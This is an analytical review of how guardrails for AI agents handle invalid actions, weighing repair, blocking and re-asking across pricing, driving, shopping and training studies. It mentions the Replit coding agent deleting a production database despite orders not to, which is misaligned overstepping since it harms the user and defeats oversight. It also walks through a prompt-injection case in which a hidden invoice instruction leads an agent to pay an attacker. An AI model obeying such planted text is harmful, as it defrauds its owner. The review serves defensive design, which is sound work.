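Under the margin prompt, the Guardian had much less to correct. The model alone raised its price to $150 early in the year and kept it there while trust and demand fell. The rules permit a price of $150, and they would allow the rise from $100 in a single week because it is exactly 50%. The Guardian could therefore slow the climb but not prevent it, and profit rose by only about 4%. The full system forecast that going above $125 would lose more through reduced trust than it gained in margin. For the Guardian to give the same protection, someone would have had to know the $125 figure in advance and write it into the specification.

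### How much of this was due to repair?

The comparison between the first two columns is fairly clean because both designs used GPT-4o with the same settings in the same market. But the Guardian's contribution includes the feedback as well as the repairs, and Akarlar didn't test them separately.

The full system's profits are weaker evidence for repair. Its control flow discards invalid candidates and replaces them, so the winning action may never have gone through the correction function. The system also has a forecaster that was trained on simulated episodes before the test. A real shop's forecaster would have to learn from a market that is harder to simulate, and Akarlar acknowledges that the forecaster's predictions could degrade when conditions change.

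None of the three designs rejected invalid actions outright, so the experiment can't be used to test Akarlar's contrast between repair and rejection. A rejecting Guardian might even have done better under the volume prompt. Suppose the price is $100 and the model proposes $50 every week. Repair lowers the price to $60 in the first week and $59 in the second. Rejection keeps it at $100, which is close to the range the full system preferred and earns $50 per unit instead of the $9 earned at $59. Rejection would not necessarily have done better, because the model could still have reached $60 by proposing a permitted cut of 40%. Any advantage also depends on last week's price having been a good one, since rejection keeps that price instead of changing it.

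Akarlar used one random seed, which gave every design the same market conditions but means that each figure in the table comes from a single run. GPT-4o ran at a temperature of 0.9, at which its answers vary between runs, so chance may have affected the results.

In another experiment, Akarlar ran the full system five more times under a balanced prompt, changing only the dollar value of trust. The results give a rough idea of how much luck might matter.

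| Value of a full point of trust | Profit | Final trust |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2.22 million | 0.835 |
| $100,000 | $2.11 million | 0.815 |
| $150,000 | $1.97 million | 0.769 |
| $200,000 | $2.05 million | 0.819 |
| $300,000 | $2.08 million | 0.846 |

The middle setting did worst on both trust and profit. If the setting explained these differences, valuing trust more should raise trust and lower profit, so some of the variation is probably noise. The profit range of about $250,000 is wider than both the $200,000 gap between the Guardian and the full system under the balanced prompt and the $70,000 that the Guardian added under the margin prompt. The Guardian's gain of about $757,000 under the volume prompt is three times the range, so that result is the most likely to recur in a rerun.

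Several of the reported figures also disagree with one another. For the model alone under the margin prompt, trust ends at 0.36 in the text and 0.47 in the results table, and 0.36 should be impossible on a scale that stops at 0.4. For the Guardian under the volume prompt, trust falls slightly in the text and rises slightly in the table. Akarlar concludes that the full system earned 130% to 198% more than the model alone, but the table gives 41% more under the balanced prompt and 21% more under the margin prompt. (Under the volume prompt, the model alone made a loss, so a percentage has no clear meaning.)

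A more serious discrepancy concerns the prompts. According to the results section, all three designs received the same biased instructions, but according to the conclusion, the full system received "identical neutral instructions across all scenarios". The results section is more detailed and probably correct. If the conclusion is correct, though, the full system was never given the biased prompts it is reported to have resisted.

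Every design relied on GPT-4o, so the study has no comparison with an ordinary pricing program. Such a baseline can be hard to beat. *AutoVend* (2026) tested five language-model agents that ran 20 simulated vending sites for 180 days, and four of them did worse than a rule-based method for managing stock. That test involved inventory more than pricing, but it shows why beating an unaided language model is not a demanding test. It would have been informative to include a fixed price of $115 as a fourth column in Akarlar's table.

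No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. Akarlar wrote the simulator, the rules and the agents. He has published the code, so others could fairly easily rerun the experiment with more seeds and add a design that rejects invalid actions without repairing them.

### What the formal check covered

Akarlar supports the record of zero violations with a formal check in TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. A program called a model checker visits every state the described system can reach and tests whether certain conditions, called invariants, hold there. It checked about 174 million states and found no violations.

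The check covered many states, but only of a simplified shop. Its agent could choose among four price changes and six advertising levels, at most 24 combinations a week, whereas GPT-4o can propose any percentage. The check also applies to a description of the Guardian, so it would miss any difference between that description and the running code.

The invariants that Akarlar lists do not include the limit on weekly price changes. The model checker could therefore have visited a state in which the price had just risen by 90% and reported no violation, as long as the new price met the other conditions.

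The repair function can produce such a rise. Suppose the price is $60 and the unit cost jumps from $50 to $80. The minimum safe price becomes at least $92, which is 15% above the new cost. A 50% increase reaches only $90. If the model proposes a 60% rise, the repair goes as follows:

1. Clipping the change to +50% gives $90.
2. The price is below $150, so the cap has no effect.
3. The price is below the minimum, so the function raises it to $92.

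The result is a 53% rise, which breaks the rule the first step enforced. The original proposal of $96 broke the same rule, so the function has replaced one invalid price with another. Reversing the steps would leave the price at $90, which breaks the other rule instead.

The excess here is only $2, but it grows with the cost. At a unit cost of $100, the minimum is $115, a rise of 92%. At $135, it is $155.25, which also exceeds the $150 cap. The code applies the minimum last, so the minimum always overrides the other rules. A manager who read only the list of rules would not know about this priority.

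The simulation could not have exposed the problem because the unit cost stayed at $50. As long as costs don't change, last week's price satisfies all three rules this week, so at least one valid price always exists. This is the same induction that protects a car whose validator always leaves it room to brake. A change in cost breaks the chain. Taking the minimum as cost plus 15%, no valid price exists when

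1.15 × unit cost > 1.5 × last week's price

At a price of $60, this happens once the cost passes about $78. If the price is already at the minimum, it happens when the cost rises by more than 50%.

Akarlar gives the simulation's opening price as $10, which is probably a misprint for $100. At $10, the rules would have conflicted in the first week, when the weekly limit allowed a price of at most $15 and the minimum was $57.50.

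### Repairing the rules one at a time or together

A safer repair function would work out the whole permitted range before it touched the proposal. For Chimera's prices, the ends of the range are

lowest price = the larger of 0.6 × last week's price and the minimum safe price

highest price = the smaller of 1.5 × last week's price and $150

If a unit costs $50 and last week's price was $60, the allowed range is $57.50 to $90, and the function moves any proposal outside it to the nearer end. If the unit costs $80 instead, the lowest allowed price is $92 but the highest is still $90. No price satisfies both limits, and the function can report the conflict before it changes anything.

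When the action is a single number, clipping it to each rule in turn gives the same answer as joint repair, provided a valid answer exists. If the ranges set by the rules overlap, each clip moves the price towards the overlap and never past it, so a later clip cannot undo an earlier one. Joint repair would therefore help Chimera only by detecting conflicts between rules.

Actions with several parts are harder to repair. In the earlier advertising example, projecting a plan onto the $10,000 cap gave $10,500 for search and −$500 for video. Raising the negative budget to zero breaks the cap again, although a valid plan of $10,000 and $0 exists. Repeating both corrections halves the excess each time, so this module would get closer to the valid plan without reaching it. *LOCU* (2026) describes a related problem in training. When a method projects an update onto several constraints in turn, the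 result can depend on the order, and the update can shrink more than necessary.

In *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) use joint repair for a robot arm that fits parts together. At each step, their software calculates one range of commands that would keep the contact force within its limit, another for the approach speed and a third for the controller's operating range. It intersects these ranges in each direction of movement and clips the proposed command once, without using a solver. In simulation, the robot completed 97.6% of peg insertions, 92.4% of gear assemblies and 89.9% of nut-threading tasks while staying within a force limit of 5 newtons.

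The robot's ranges can also fail to overlap. The software then clips the command in sequence, first for the operating range, then for speed, then for force, and finally to the commands that the robot can accept. Force generally takes precedence over speed because its clip comes later. Chimera uses the same mechanism, but Bagci and colleagues state the order as a priority rule and say what they can still prove. Their main guarantee applies only when the ranges overlap. Otherwise, a weaker guarantee covers force alone, and it holds only if the last clip leaves the force correction unchanged and the controller remains in its normal operating range.

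An explicit priority order should affect behaviour only when the rules conflict. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) makes this distinction for a planner that applies constraints in tiers. In its main experiment, an obstacle blocks an entire lane, so the planner must relax a constraint to finish the task, and the order determines which one. In a companion experiment, the planner can respect both an obstacle and a workspace boundary, and the researchers expected that reversing the tiers would change nothing. Akarlar's simulation resembles the companion experiment. Its unit cost was constant, so no run could show which of the Guardian's rules had priority.

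Akarlar recognises part of this problem, listing the Guardian's reliance on heuristic repair as a limitation of Chimera and suggesting a solver that could find the least-bad action when no action satisfies every rule.

Another safeguard is to require proof that a repair worked, as *LEANGUARD* (2026) does for tool calls. It searches for new arguments and returns a repaired call only with a machine-checked proof that the whole policy permits it. No such proof exists for a price of $92 after a rise from $60, so a system of this kind would return no repair. The proof holds only for the state in which the search ran, so the repaired call goes through the normal check again before execution. A valid repair may exist even if the search fails. The researchers have tested the method on recorded calls that the policy had denied, but the running system doesn't use it yet.

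### Later versions block

Akarlar's later software moves away from repair. chimera-runtime, a package for controlling what agents do, gives one of three verdicts: allow, block or ask a human. One of its sample rules prevents managers from approving more than $250,000. If an agent tries to approve $300,000 on a manager's behalf, the software blocks the approval instead of reducing it to $250,000.

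Akarlar's rule language, CSL-Core, likewise lets a designer choose between blocking a violation, warning about it and logging it, but not correcting it. CSL-Core's *Runtime Guard* code returns a list of violations and, by default, raises an error when it blocks an action, but it never computes a substitute. CSL-Core's *Philosophy* justifies this on the grounds that a secure system should block by default, including when it cannot interpret data. This is nearly the opposite of Akarlar's original argument for repair.

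According to its project page, CSL-Core now powers all of Chimera's safety policies for e-commerce and trading. Chimera may still run its own repair function in addition to these checks. In Akarlar's published benchmark, CSL-Core blocked all 22 attempted attacks and allowed all 15 legitimate operations. However, the benchmark measures blocking rather than repair, and there is no new version of the pricing experiment to compare with the old one.

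The newer software, CSL-Core, checks for conflicts before deployment. It uses Z3, a program that tests whether logical conditions can hold together, to find rules that contradict each other, such as a pair that requires the same number to be below 100 and above 200. Chimera's conflict is harder to find because the minimum price and the weekly limit are compatible in most weeks. A test that checks only whether the two rules can ever hold together would pass them. The designer needs to check whether a valid price exists for every combination of unit cost and previous price, which gives the inequality above.

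If the conflict arose, a guard that only blocks would reject both $90 and $92. The price would stay at $60, and the shop would lose $20 on every unit sold, because each unit costs it $80. The original Guardian would set the price at $92, which would earn the shop $12 a unit but break the weekly limit. Blocking wouldn't keep the shop within its rules either, because $60 is below the minimum price.

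## When should a system repair, and when should it block or ask again?

Blocking can leave a shop with a loss-making price, but the problem is more urgent for a machine that keeps moving. *From Refusal to Recovery* argues against flag-and-block guardrails with the example of a car approaching an obstacle at speed. Refusing to steer is itself an action, because the car then stays on its course and crashes.

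### A guardrail that takes the wheel

*From Refusal to Recovery* calls its alternative ReGuard. It has the usual three parts of a safety filter: a monitor, a fallback policy and a switching rule. All three rely on a margin, which measures how far the world is from failure. For the car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart total.

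The monitor estimates a quantity Q(z, a), where z is the agent's picture of the situation and a is the proposed action:

Q(z, a) = the smallest margin the system will ever have if it takes action a now and then does its best to stay safe

Suppose the car could steer left now and pass the obstacle with 2 m to spare. Q for steering left is then 2. If driving straight on for another moment would make a collision unavoidable, Q for going straight is negative, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet. The fallback policy chooses the action with the highest Q, and the switching rule is:

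executed action = a if Q(z, a) > 0, and the fallback policy's action otherwise

This is replacement, not projection.

Nobody can calculate Q exactly from a written description of a road, so the researchers used trial and error in a simulator to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate it. The simulated car travels at a constant speed, and the agent can only steer left, steer right or go straight. In the first test, the policies apparently steered the whole way instead of stepping in for another agent.

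| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard used only text and came fairly close to the policy with perfect information. The two GPT models had no special training for the task, and newer models might do better.

Unlike the shields described earlier, ReGuard has no written rules to check and no proof of safety. Its monitor also overestimated the fallback policy's ability to recover, detecting only 56% of the proposed actions that would have left that policy unable to avoid failure. Training ReGuard requires a simulator that reports failures reliably, which many tasks lack.

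### Why blocking looked safest

The researchers then used ReGuard to protect three Llama agents of different sizes. ReGuard intervened only when its monitor raised an alarm. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a flag-and-block guardrail that they retrained for driving. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents, but LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate.

LlamaGuard had the fewest violations because it stopped the simulation when it detected danger. A run that ended just before a collision didn't count as a failure, but the car never reached its goal either, so the success rate was no higher than without a guardrail. A real car can't leave the road in the middle of a drive. Measuring only violations would have made this blocking system look best.

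The researchers kept LlamaGuard's monitor and tested two recovery policies that steer after an alarm. Neither raised the success rate substantially, although one had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered the whole way. This is the experiment's cleanest comparison between blocking and repair because the monitor stayed the same.

The fault was in the monitor, whose training labels recorded only whether the next action would cause a failure. It could therefore approve an action that made a later collision unavoidable. By the time it raised an alarm, the recovery policy often had too little time to steer clear. The braking car had the same problem when its validator checked only the next half second. ReGuard learns its monitor and fallback policy together, so it can intervene while the fallback policy still has time to work.

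### When refusing costs little

In a second setting, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout. One cart held seven items costing $469.89, and the agent could remove at most five. Llama-3.1-8B removed some cheap items early and reached checkout with a total of $118.98. ReGuard removed the right five and finished at $40.94.

ReGuard met the budget from seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%). GPT-4o also managed seven without special training, while the Llama models managed four or five. A difference of two or three carts is weak evidence that ReGuard outperforms the Llama models, and the tie with GPT-4o suggests that some tasks don't need a specially trained recovery policy.

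The case against refusal is also weaker here, because a guardrail that blocked the $118.98 checkout would have kept the shopper within budget, and they could have sorted out the cart later. Repair has to guess what the shopper wants, since four pairs of items from that cart cost less than $50 and the budget doesn't indicate which pair to keep.

In the third setting, a simulated human drove and made the final decision, so ReGuard could suggest repairs but not carry them out. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. A driver who followed only advice that seemed urgent improved from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action in these tests, so it only had to word the advice persuasively.

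### Asking again, with reasons

Asking the language model again is useful when a checker can tell that a proposed action is wrong but can't work out what would be right. *OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in simulated factories with hidden faults. The paper uses "repair" to mean the agent's task of fixing the factory. When the checker finds a problem with a proposed action, it returns reasons and the language model tries again.

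Suppose a machine has stopped and the storage unit that supplies it is empty. An old maintenance record shows that refilling the storage solved a similar problem, but in that case no new material was arriving. The agent proposes a refill, and the check proceeds as follows:

1. The checker finds that the storage is empty, as the old explanation requires.
2. It finds no reading for incoming material, so the explanation remains unconfirmed.
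3. It reports the missing reading to the language model, which can inspect the conveyor before trying again.
4. If no material is arriving, the explanation is confirmed and supports a refill. If material is arriving, the evidence refutes the explanation and the model needs another one.

The reasons therefore help the agent decide what to investigate. A purely symbolic repair module could reject the refill, but it could not reliably choose which of the factory's many other parts to replace.

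On 36 medium-sized tasks, OntoAct fixed 83.3% of the faults, compared with 66.7% for the best alternative. It averaged 2.4 unsuccessful interventions per task, compared with 11.9. These gains come from the whole system, including the knowledge it extracts from maintenance records.

In these tasks, the checker explicitly refuted 139 choices. Of these, 137 targeted the wrong part of the factory, and the system withheld or revised all 137 in the same turn. But there were only 31 distinct mistakes among them, so the model proposed each one more than four times on average. Telling the model why a choice was wrong didn't reliably stop it from repeating the error later.

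Lee and colleagues also tested the system in a survival game with altered rules. In 70 cases, the agent's first proposal broke a resource rule that the system had learned correctly. The agent changed all 70 proposals before acting, and 54 of the new actions succeeded. It still issued 363 commands without the necessary resources, all for actions whose resource rules it hadn't learned. Lee and colleagues describe their checker as a step towards auditability, "not a safety guarantee".

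The checker needs to be more reliable than the model it checks. In *VerAct*, Nguyen found that performance fell by 41% when language models verified actions, mainly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic errors. VerAct has a language model propose actions and a symbolic component verify them. Over 28,080 episodes with four language models, it completed 80.1% of tasks without breaking any constraints, compared with 15.4% for guardrails that relied on generated code. In the abstract, Nguyen attributes this to separating proposal from verification and does not credit any particular response to a failed check. The result therefore supports symbolic checking more directly than it supports regeneration.

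*RefineAct* (Batole, Khomh and Rajan, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's request into logical rules and checks each action against them. Suppose the user asks an agent to send Alice $500 if the account holds more than $1,000. If the agent proposes the transfer first, the checker blocks it and returns an explanation that the agent must check the balance. Once the agent has done so, the transfer still requires the user's confirmation.

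Across 144 simulated tasks, the checker approved about half of the 1,081 proposed actions outright. It sent 27% back for revision, required confirmation for 21% and rejected 1% as too dangerous. Agents corrected 68% of the blocked actions, but the rate ranged from 95% for software development to 51% for smart-home devices and robots. The share of tasks with a safety failure fell from 77% to 39%, and the helpfulness score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3.

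Some of this improvement may have come from a stronger model. The paper says in one place that both versions of the agent used equivalent models, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, but in another that the checked agent used the more capable o1.

### When the attempts run out

Regeneration still needs a final response if the model never produces a valid action. The systems in this table handle repeated failure very differently.

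| System | After a failed check | After the last permitted attempt |
|---|---|---|
| OntoAct | Returns reasons and asks for another proposal | Passes the last proposal and its verdict to the executor, which may carry it out |
| RefineAct | Returns reasons and suggests corrective actions | Usually carries out the last proposal |

OntoAct allows two proposals per turn in the factory and five in its other tests, while RefineAct allows three retries. Carrying out the last proposal makes some sense in a simulated factory, where a wrong replacement only wastes a turn, but it is a poor default for a bank transfer. An operator who sees "blocked" in the log might reasonably assume the action never happened.

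*VReAct* (2026) instead declines to answer as a last resort. In a small pilot, two agents without verification answered none of ten questions, because every run reached a limit on steps or text. A verified version answered eight and declined the other two. Declining is sensible when an agent is answering questions, but it brings back the problem of inaction when the agent is controlling a car.

A system can also intervene before the model finishes writing an action. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for rules such as authenticating a user before opening private data. If the model starts to write an action that breaks a rule, the system goes back and samples a compliant one. The model still chooses the action, but it doesn't need to finish an invalid one and read an explanation of why it was rejected.

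The word "repair" can again be misleading. *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* uses the term "intelligent repairs", but the language model revises the plan itself, based on the checker's explanation of why it is unsafe.

### Choosing a response for each rule

One agent may need different responses for different rules. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a language for writing rules that each specify a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. For example, a rule for money transfers can require the user to confirm any payment to someone who isn't a verified family member.

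Guardrails AI, a software library for checking language-model outputs, offers a similar choice. Its *Error and Remediation* lists seven options for a failed check, and operators choose one for each validator. The table matches both sets of options to the responses discussed here.

| Response | AgentSpec | Guardrails AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | `stop` | `EXCEPTION` raises an error; `REFRAIN` returns nothing |
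| Ask the model again | `llm_self_examine` | `REASK` |
| Repair | `invoke_action` runs a predefined action | `FIX` changes the output; `FILTER` removes an invalid field |
| Repair, then ask again if the result fails | No built-in option | `FIX_REASK` |
| Ask a person | `user_inspection` | No built-in option |
| Record the failure and continue | No built-in option | `NOOP` |

Guardrails AI's *OnFail Actions* shows that a valid repair may preserve little of the original output. In its example, a validator checks for offensive words, and the model writes "damn you!" `FIX` deletes the offensive word and returns "you!", which passes the check but is not a meaningful reply. `REASK` would give the model a chance to write a better one.

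Guardrails AI recommends fixes and retries for simple uses, but advises developers to switch to exceptions as their applications become more complex. An exception stops the normal process and lets the developer's own code decide what to do next. That code could refuse, or it could make a repair suited to the situation.

Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three kinds of agent and used a different main response for each. For agents that write code, reviewers inspected suspicious programs. The rules caught more than 90% of the risky programs. According to the published counts, reviewers judged 58 of the 333 flagged programs harmless and let them run, whereas an automatic block would have stopped them.

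The rules could stop simulated household robots from taking dangerous actions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The robots completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category without the rules and none with them. Success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. Stopping works well here because leaving the water in the mug does no harm.

For self-driving cars, the rules changed how the vehicle drove. One rule increased its following, yielding and overtaking distances when another vehicle came within 10 m. The cars obeyed the law in every run of the eight test scenarios. Wang and colleagues also asked a language model to write driving rules, which prevented violations in only five scenarios. The model's collision rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within 5 m, which could cause an accident with the car behind.

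Checking the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, so speed is rarely a reason to avoid such rules. But the tests don't show which response is best for a given violation, because each kind of agent faced different dangers.

### Four things to settle before repairing

These cases suggest four considerations for choosing a response. The designer can work through them for each rule before deployment.

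Before choosing to block an action, the designer has to consider what will happen if the system does nothing. A moving car needs a repair or a fallback action because it will keep moving, while a shopping cart can usually wait. The harm from waiting may also change over time, since a delayed payment can be harmless today but cause a missed deadline next week.

A system should repair an invalid action when one repair is clearly intended, such as adding a missing bracket to a tool call. When several valid actions would mean different things to the user, as when a repair has to choose two items from a shopping cart, the system should ask the model or the user, unless someone has already specified how to choose. The moving car is an exception, because any safe path is better than a crash.

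The choice between repairing an action and blocking it or asking again depends partly on **whether its effect can be undone**. A shop can correct a wrongly repaired price the next day, though it may have lost some sales, but a deleted database may be gone for good. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a user's production database despite being told not to make destructive changes without permission. Batole and colleagues use this incident to illustrate how a checker could block the deletion and ask the agent for a safer way to update the database.

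**The choice depends partly on whether the violation concerns quantity or authority.** If an advertising plan exceeds its cap, reducing the amount can fix it, because the action itself is allowed. One of the dangers that Kamath and colleagues describe is a refund to an unauthorised payment method. Reducing that refund wouldn't fix the violation, because the money would still go to the wrong place.

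A limit on quantity can also be a limit on authority, like the $250,000 approval limit for managers in Akarlar's later software. Cutting a $300,000 approval to $250,000 might commit the company to a purchase it can't complete, so the system should block the approval and ask someone more senior.

The table applies these considerations to several cases.

| Proposal | If nothing happens | One intended repair? | Can it be undone? | Best response |
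|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering towards an obstacle | The car crashes | Any safe path will do | No | Repair |
| A tool call with a missing bracket | The task waits | Yes | The repair doesn't change the request | Repair |
| Advertising $4,000 over the cap | The shop misses a week of advertising | Yes, if the owner has chosen how to share the cut | No, but the cap limits the cost | Repair, using the owner's choice |
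| Replacing the wrong factory part | The fault remains | No | Usually, at some cost | Ask the model again |
| Deleting a database without permission | The data remains | No | Perhaps not | Block and ask the user |

### A valid payment to a thief

Authority matters most when someone is trying to misuse the agent. Suppose the shop's agent also pays invoices, and an attacker hides text in one invoice telling it to send $9,000 to a certain account. This is a prompt injection, an attempt to make a language model treat text it reads as an instruction from its user. The model proposes the payment, but the specification limits each payment to $5,000.

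If an attacker requests a payment above a $5,000 limit, a repair module that uses projection cuts it to $5,000. The reduced payment follows the rule but is still theft. Projection also gives the attacker the largest payment allowed, even if they don't know the limit and ask for $1 million. If the module rejected excessive payments instead, the attacker would have to guess an amount within the limit.

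Asking the model again isn't safe either, because the attacker's instruction is still in its context. If the system explains that the payment exceeds $5,000, the model might send $5,000 now and $4,000 in a second payment.

All four considerations favour blocking the payment. Not paying the attacker does no harm. The shop's owner never intended to make the payment, so no positive amount is a good repair. The bank may be unable to recover the money. The real violation also concerns who receives the payment, but the only rule that detected it checks the amount.

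The specification therefore also needs a rule about recipients. If the attacker had asked for $4,000, the payment limit wouldn't have caught it. A list of approved suppliers would catch both payments, as long as the agent can't add new accounts to the list. The module should check the recipient before trying to correct the amount, and check the whole payment again after any change.

Writing complete authority rules is difficult. RefineAct's agents still had safety failures in 47% of financial tasks, compared with 74% without the checker. Batole and colleagues attribute the remaining failures partly to payments that need several authorisation steps, since the rules generated from a user's request may miss some of them.

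Blocking alone isn't enough when an attacker can influence a moving machine. Suppose a planted instruction tells a car to swerve towards a barrier. Projection would choose the safe steering angle closest to the proposed one, which could take the car as near to the barrier as the rules allow. A fallback policy that ignores the proposal gives the attacker much less control over where the car goes, although the attacker might still be able to trigger the fallback repeatedly.

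The $5,000 limit will also apply to honest payments. A regular supplier might send a real invoice for $9,000, and paying only $5,000 would leave the shop owing $4,000. If the module can't distinguish this invoice from the planted one, it should hold the payment and ask a manager. This briefly delays an honest payment, but it gives the manager a chance to stop a theft before any money leaves the account.

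## How does repair affect what the model learns?

If a model is still in training when the system repairs its actions, the repairs also change what it learns. Suppose the advertising agent again proposes $8,000 for search and $6,000 for video, and the module projects this plan onto the $10,000 cap. The shop spends $6,000 on search and $4,000 on video and earns a profit of $3,000. The agent has to learn from a profit that came from a plan it didn't propose.

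A guardrail that only blocks has this credit problem too, but it teaches the agent more clearly to avoid invalid plans. If the guardrail rejected the $14,000 plan, the shop would spend nothing on advertising. As long as advertising is profitable, the agent would learn that invalid plans lead to poor results. Repair weakens that lesson because an invalid plan, once repaired, can still earn a good profit.

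### Four ways to record a repair

A reinforcement-learning agent trains on records of the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to record a repaired action. The table applies them to the advertising plan, with an assumed penalty of $500 per repair.

| What the record contains | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original action | $8,000 and $6,000 | $3,000 |
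| Original action with a penalty | $8,000 and $6,000 | $2,500 |
| Executed action | $6,000 and $4,000 | $3,000 |
| Both, as two records | $8,000 and $6,000; $6,000 and $4,000 | $2,500; $3,000 |

Recording the original action teaches the agent what happens when it proposes that action with the module in place. The record is accurate while the module is running, but it links overspending to a good profit. Adding a penalty makes the invalid plan look worse than a valid plan with the same result, but the reward then no longer measures profit alone, so the agent may give up some profit to avoid penalties.

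Recording the executed action gives the agent correct information about the market, since $6,000 and $4,000 did earn $3,000. But the agent doesn't learn that its plan was invalid. It also never sees a result for any plan above the cap, so its estimates for those plans are guesses.

Training on the executed action can also be unsuitable for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the agent's current policy chose the actions in the training data. That assumption fails if the repair module chose an action that the agent would almost never have picked. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose. Recording both the proposed and executed actions gives the agent more information but has the same drawback for on-policy training.

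Masking avoids the credit problem when the agent chooses from a list, because the system always executes the action the agent chose. Hamilton and colleagues plan to test another option, in which the system would simulate the invalid action and add its estimated result to the training data. The agent could then learn from the mistake without executing the action.

### Different mistakes with the same reward

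Suppose the agent proposes $10,000 for search and $8,000 for video. This is $8,000 over the cap, so the module takes $4,000 from each channel and the shop again spends $6,000 and $4,000. The new plan exceeds the cap by twice as much as the old one but earns the same profit. This is action aliasing, and the agent can't tell from the reward which plan was worse.

The agent can still learn how to divide the money, but not how much to spend in total. The module turns a proposal of $9,000 and $5,000 into $7,000 and $3,000, which may earn a different profit. But suppose the most profitable plan is $5,000 and $3,000. The agent should then cut each of its original budgets, $8,000 and $6,000, by $3,000. Cutting each by $1,000 first would give $7,000 and $5,000, which the module would again turn into $6,000 and $4,000. The profit would stay the same, so the agent wouldn't learn to keep cutting.

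The problem is worse at a corner of the safe action set. Any plan that gives search at least $10,000 more than video is repaired to $10,000 for search and $0 for video. Well inside that region, small changes to either budget don't change the repaired plan.

Markgraf and colleagues show that repair's effect on training depends on whether the designer treats the repair module as part of the environment or as part of the policy. They study agents with a learned actor, which proposes actions, and a learned critic, which predicts total future reward. Training adjusts the actor's proposals to increase the critic's prediction.

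If the module is part of the environment, the critic learns to predict the reward for each original proposal. An accurate critic predicts the same reward for a proposal of $8,000 and $6,000 as for one of $10,000 and $8,000. Its predictions are flat in that direction, so the actor gets no signal to reduce the total. Markgraf and colleagues call this a "flat-lining critic". An inaccurate critic may help, because its errors can create a slope.

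If the module is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only executed actions. To improve the proposals, the training algorithm has to work backwards through the projection by calculating how a small change in each proposed budget would affect each executed budget. The Jacobian is the table of these effects. When the total proposed budget is above the cap, adding $1 to the proposed search budget raises the executed search budget by 50 cents and lowers the executed video budget by 50 cents. Adding $1 to the proposed video budget does the reverse.

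If the agent adds $1 to both budgets, these effects cancel out and the executed plan stays the same. The Jacobian is therefore rank-deficient, meaning at least one direction of change in the proposal has no effect on the output. Unlike the problem with the flat-lining critic, this one doesn't depend on how accurate the critic is.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both designs have the same best possible reward. For some algorithms that sample actions from a learned distribution, the training updates are also identical. The designs differ when the policy always proposes the same action in a given state and its critic evaluates individual actions.

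### Making the size of the mistake visible

When the module is part of the environment, the usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed action and the repaired one. If budgets are measured in thousands of dollars, the squared distance is 8 for a plan of $8,000 and $6,000, and 32 for a plan of $10,000 and $8,000. The second plan's penalty is therefore four times as large, which gives the agent an incentive to move towards the cap.

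This penalty isn't enough when the module is part of the policy, because the training signal still has to pass through the rank-deficient Jacobian. One alternative adds the squared distance directly to the training objective, which pulls each proposal towards its repaired version. The pull stops once the proposal reaches the cap, so it can't guide the agent to a better plan well below the cap. It also doesn't account for how the current action affects later repairs.

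Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts the total future penalty for each original proposal. Its signal doesn't pass through the projection and can move proposals into the interior of the safe action set.

They tested these remedies on four simulated tasks with TD3, an algorithm that uses the kind of policy for which the two designs differ. The table shows the average reward, using the best result from four penalty strengths for each remedy. Numbers closer to zero are better.

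| Task | Environment | Environment, with penalty | Policy | Policy, with direct distance term | Policy, with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Stabilising a drone | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigating past obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Managing a building's energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

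Treating the module as part of the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks without a remedy, but often did best with one. Choosing the best penalty strength after seeing the results makes the remedies look somewhat better than they would in practice. Each average also comes from only seven training runs, and results varied widely. Training with the module as part of the policy took about 3 to 12 times as long.

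The best remedy seems to depend on where the best safe action lies. The penalty critic worked better in the pendulum and drone tasks, which required staying near a position in the middle of the safe region. In the navigation task, the shortest route passed close to obstacles, so the best safe action was usually on the boundary, and the simpler distance term was enough to bring the proposals there.

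A strong penalty can also lower the reward, and it doesn't always reduce repairs. In the energy task, doubling the penalty strength from 0.5 to 1 eliminated repairs, but the average reward was −23.1, compared with −16.1 without any penalty. In the navigation task, Markgraf and colleagues also trained A2C, an algorithm that chooses actions at random from a learned distribution. As they strengthened the penalty, repairs rose from 57 to 100 per run and the reward fell from −19.5 to −56.1.

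### Which record works best?

Krasowski and colleagues had compared the four kinds of record in an earlier benchmark. They trained agents to balance a pendulum and stabilise a simulated drone, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. The agents with repair or masking never broke the safety rules, while the unprotected agents broke them even after training had converged.

On the drone task, replacing invalid proposals with random safe actions gave a higher average reward than projection or masking and needed fewer interventions. For both replacement and projection, recording the original action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. These agents outperformed the average unprotected agent.

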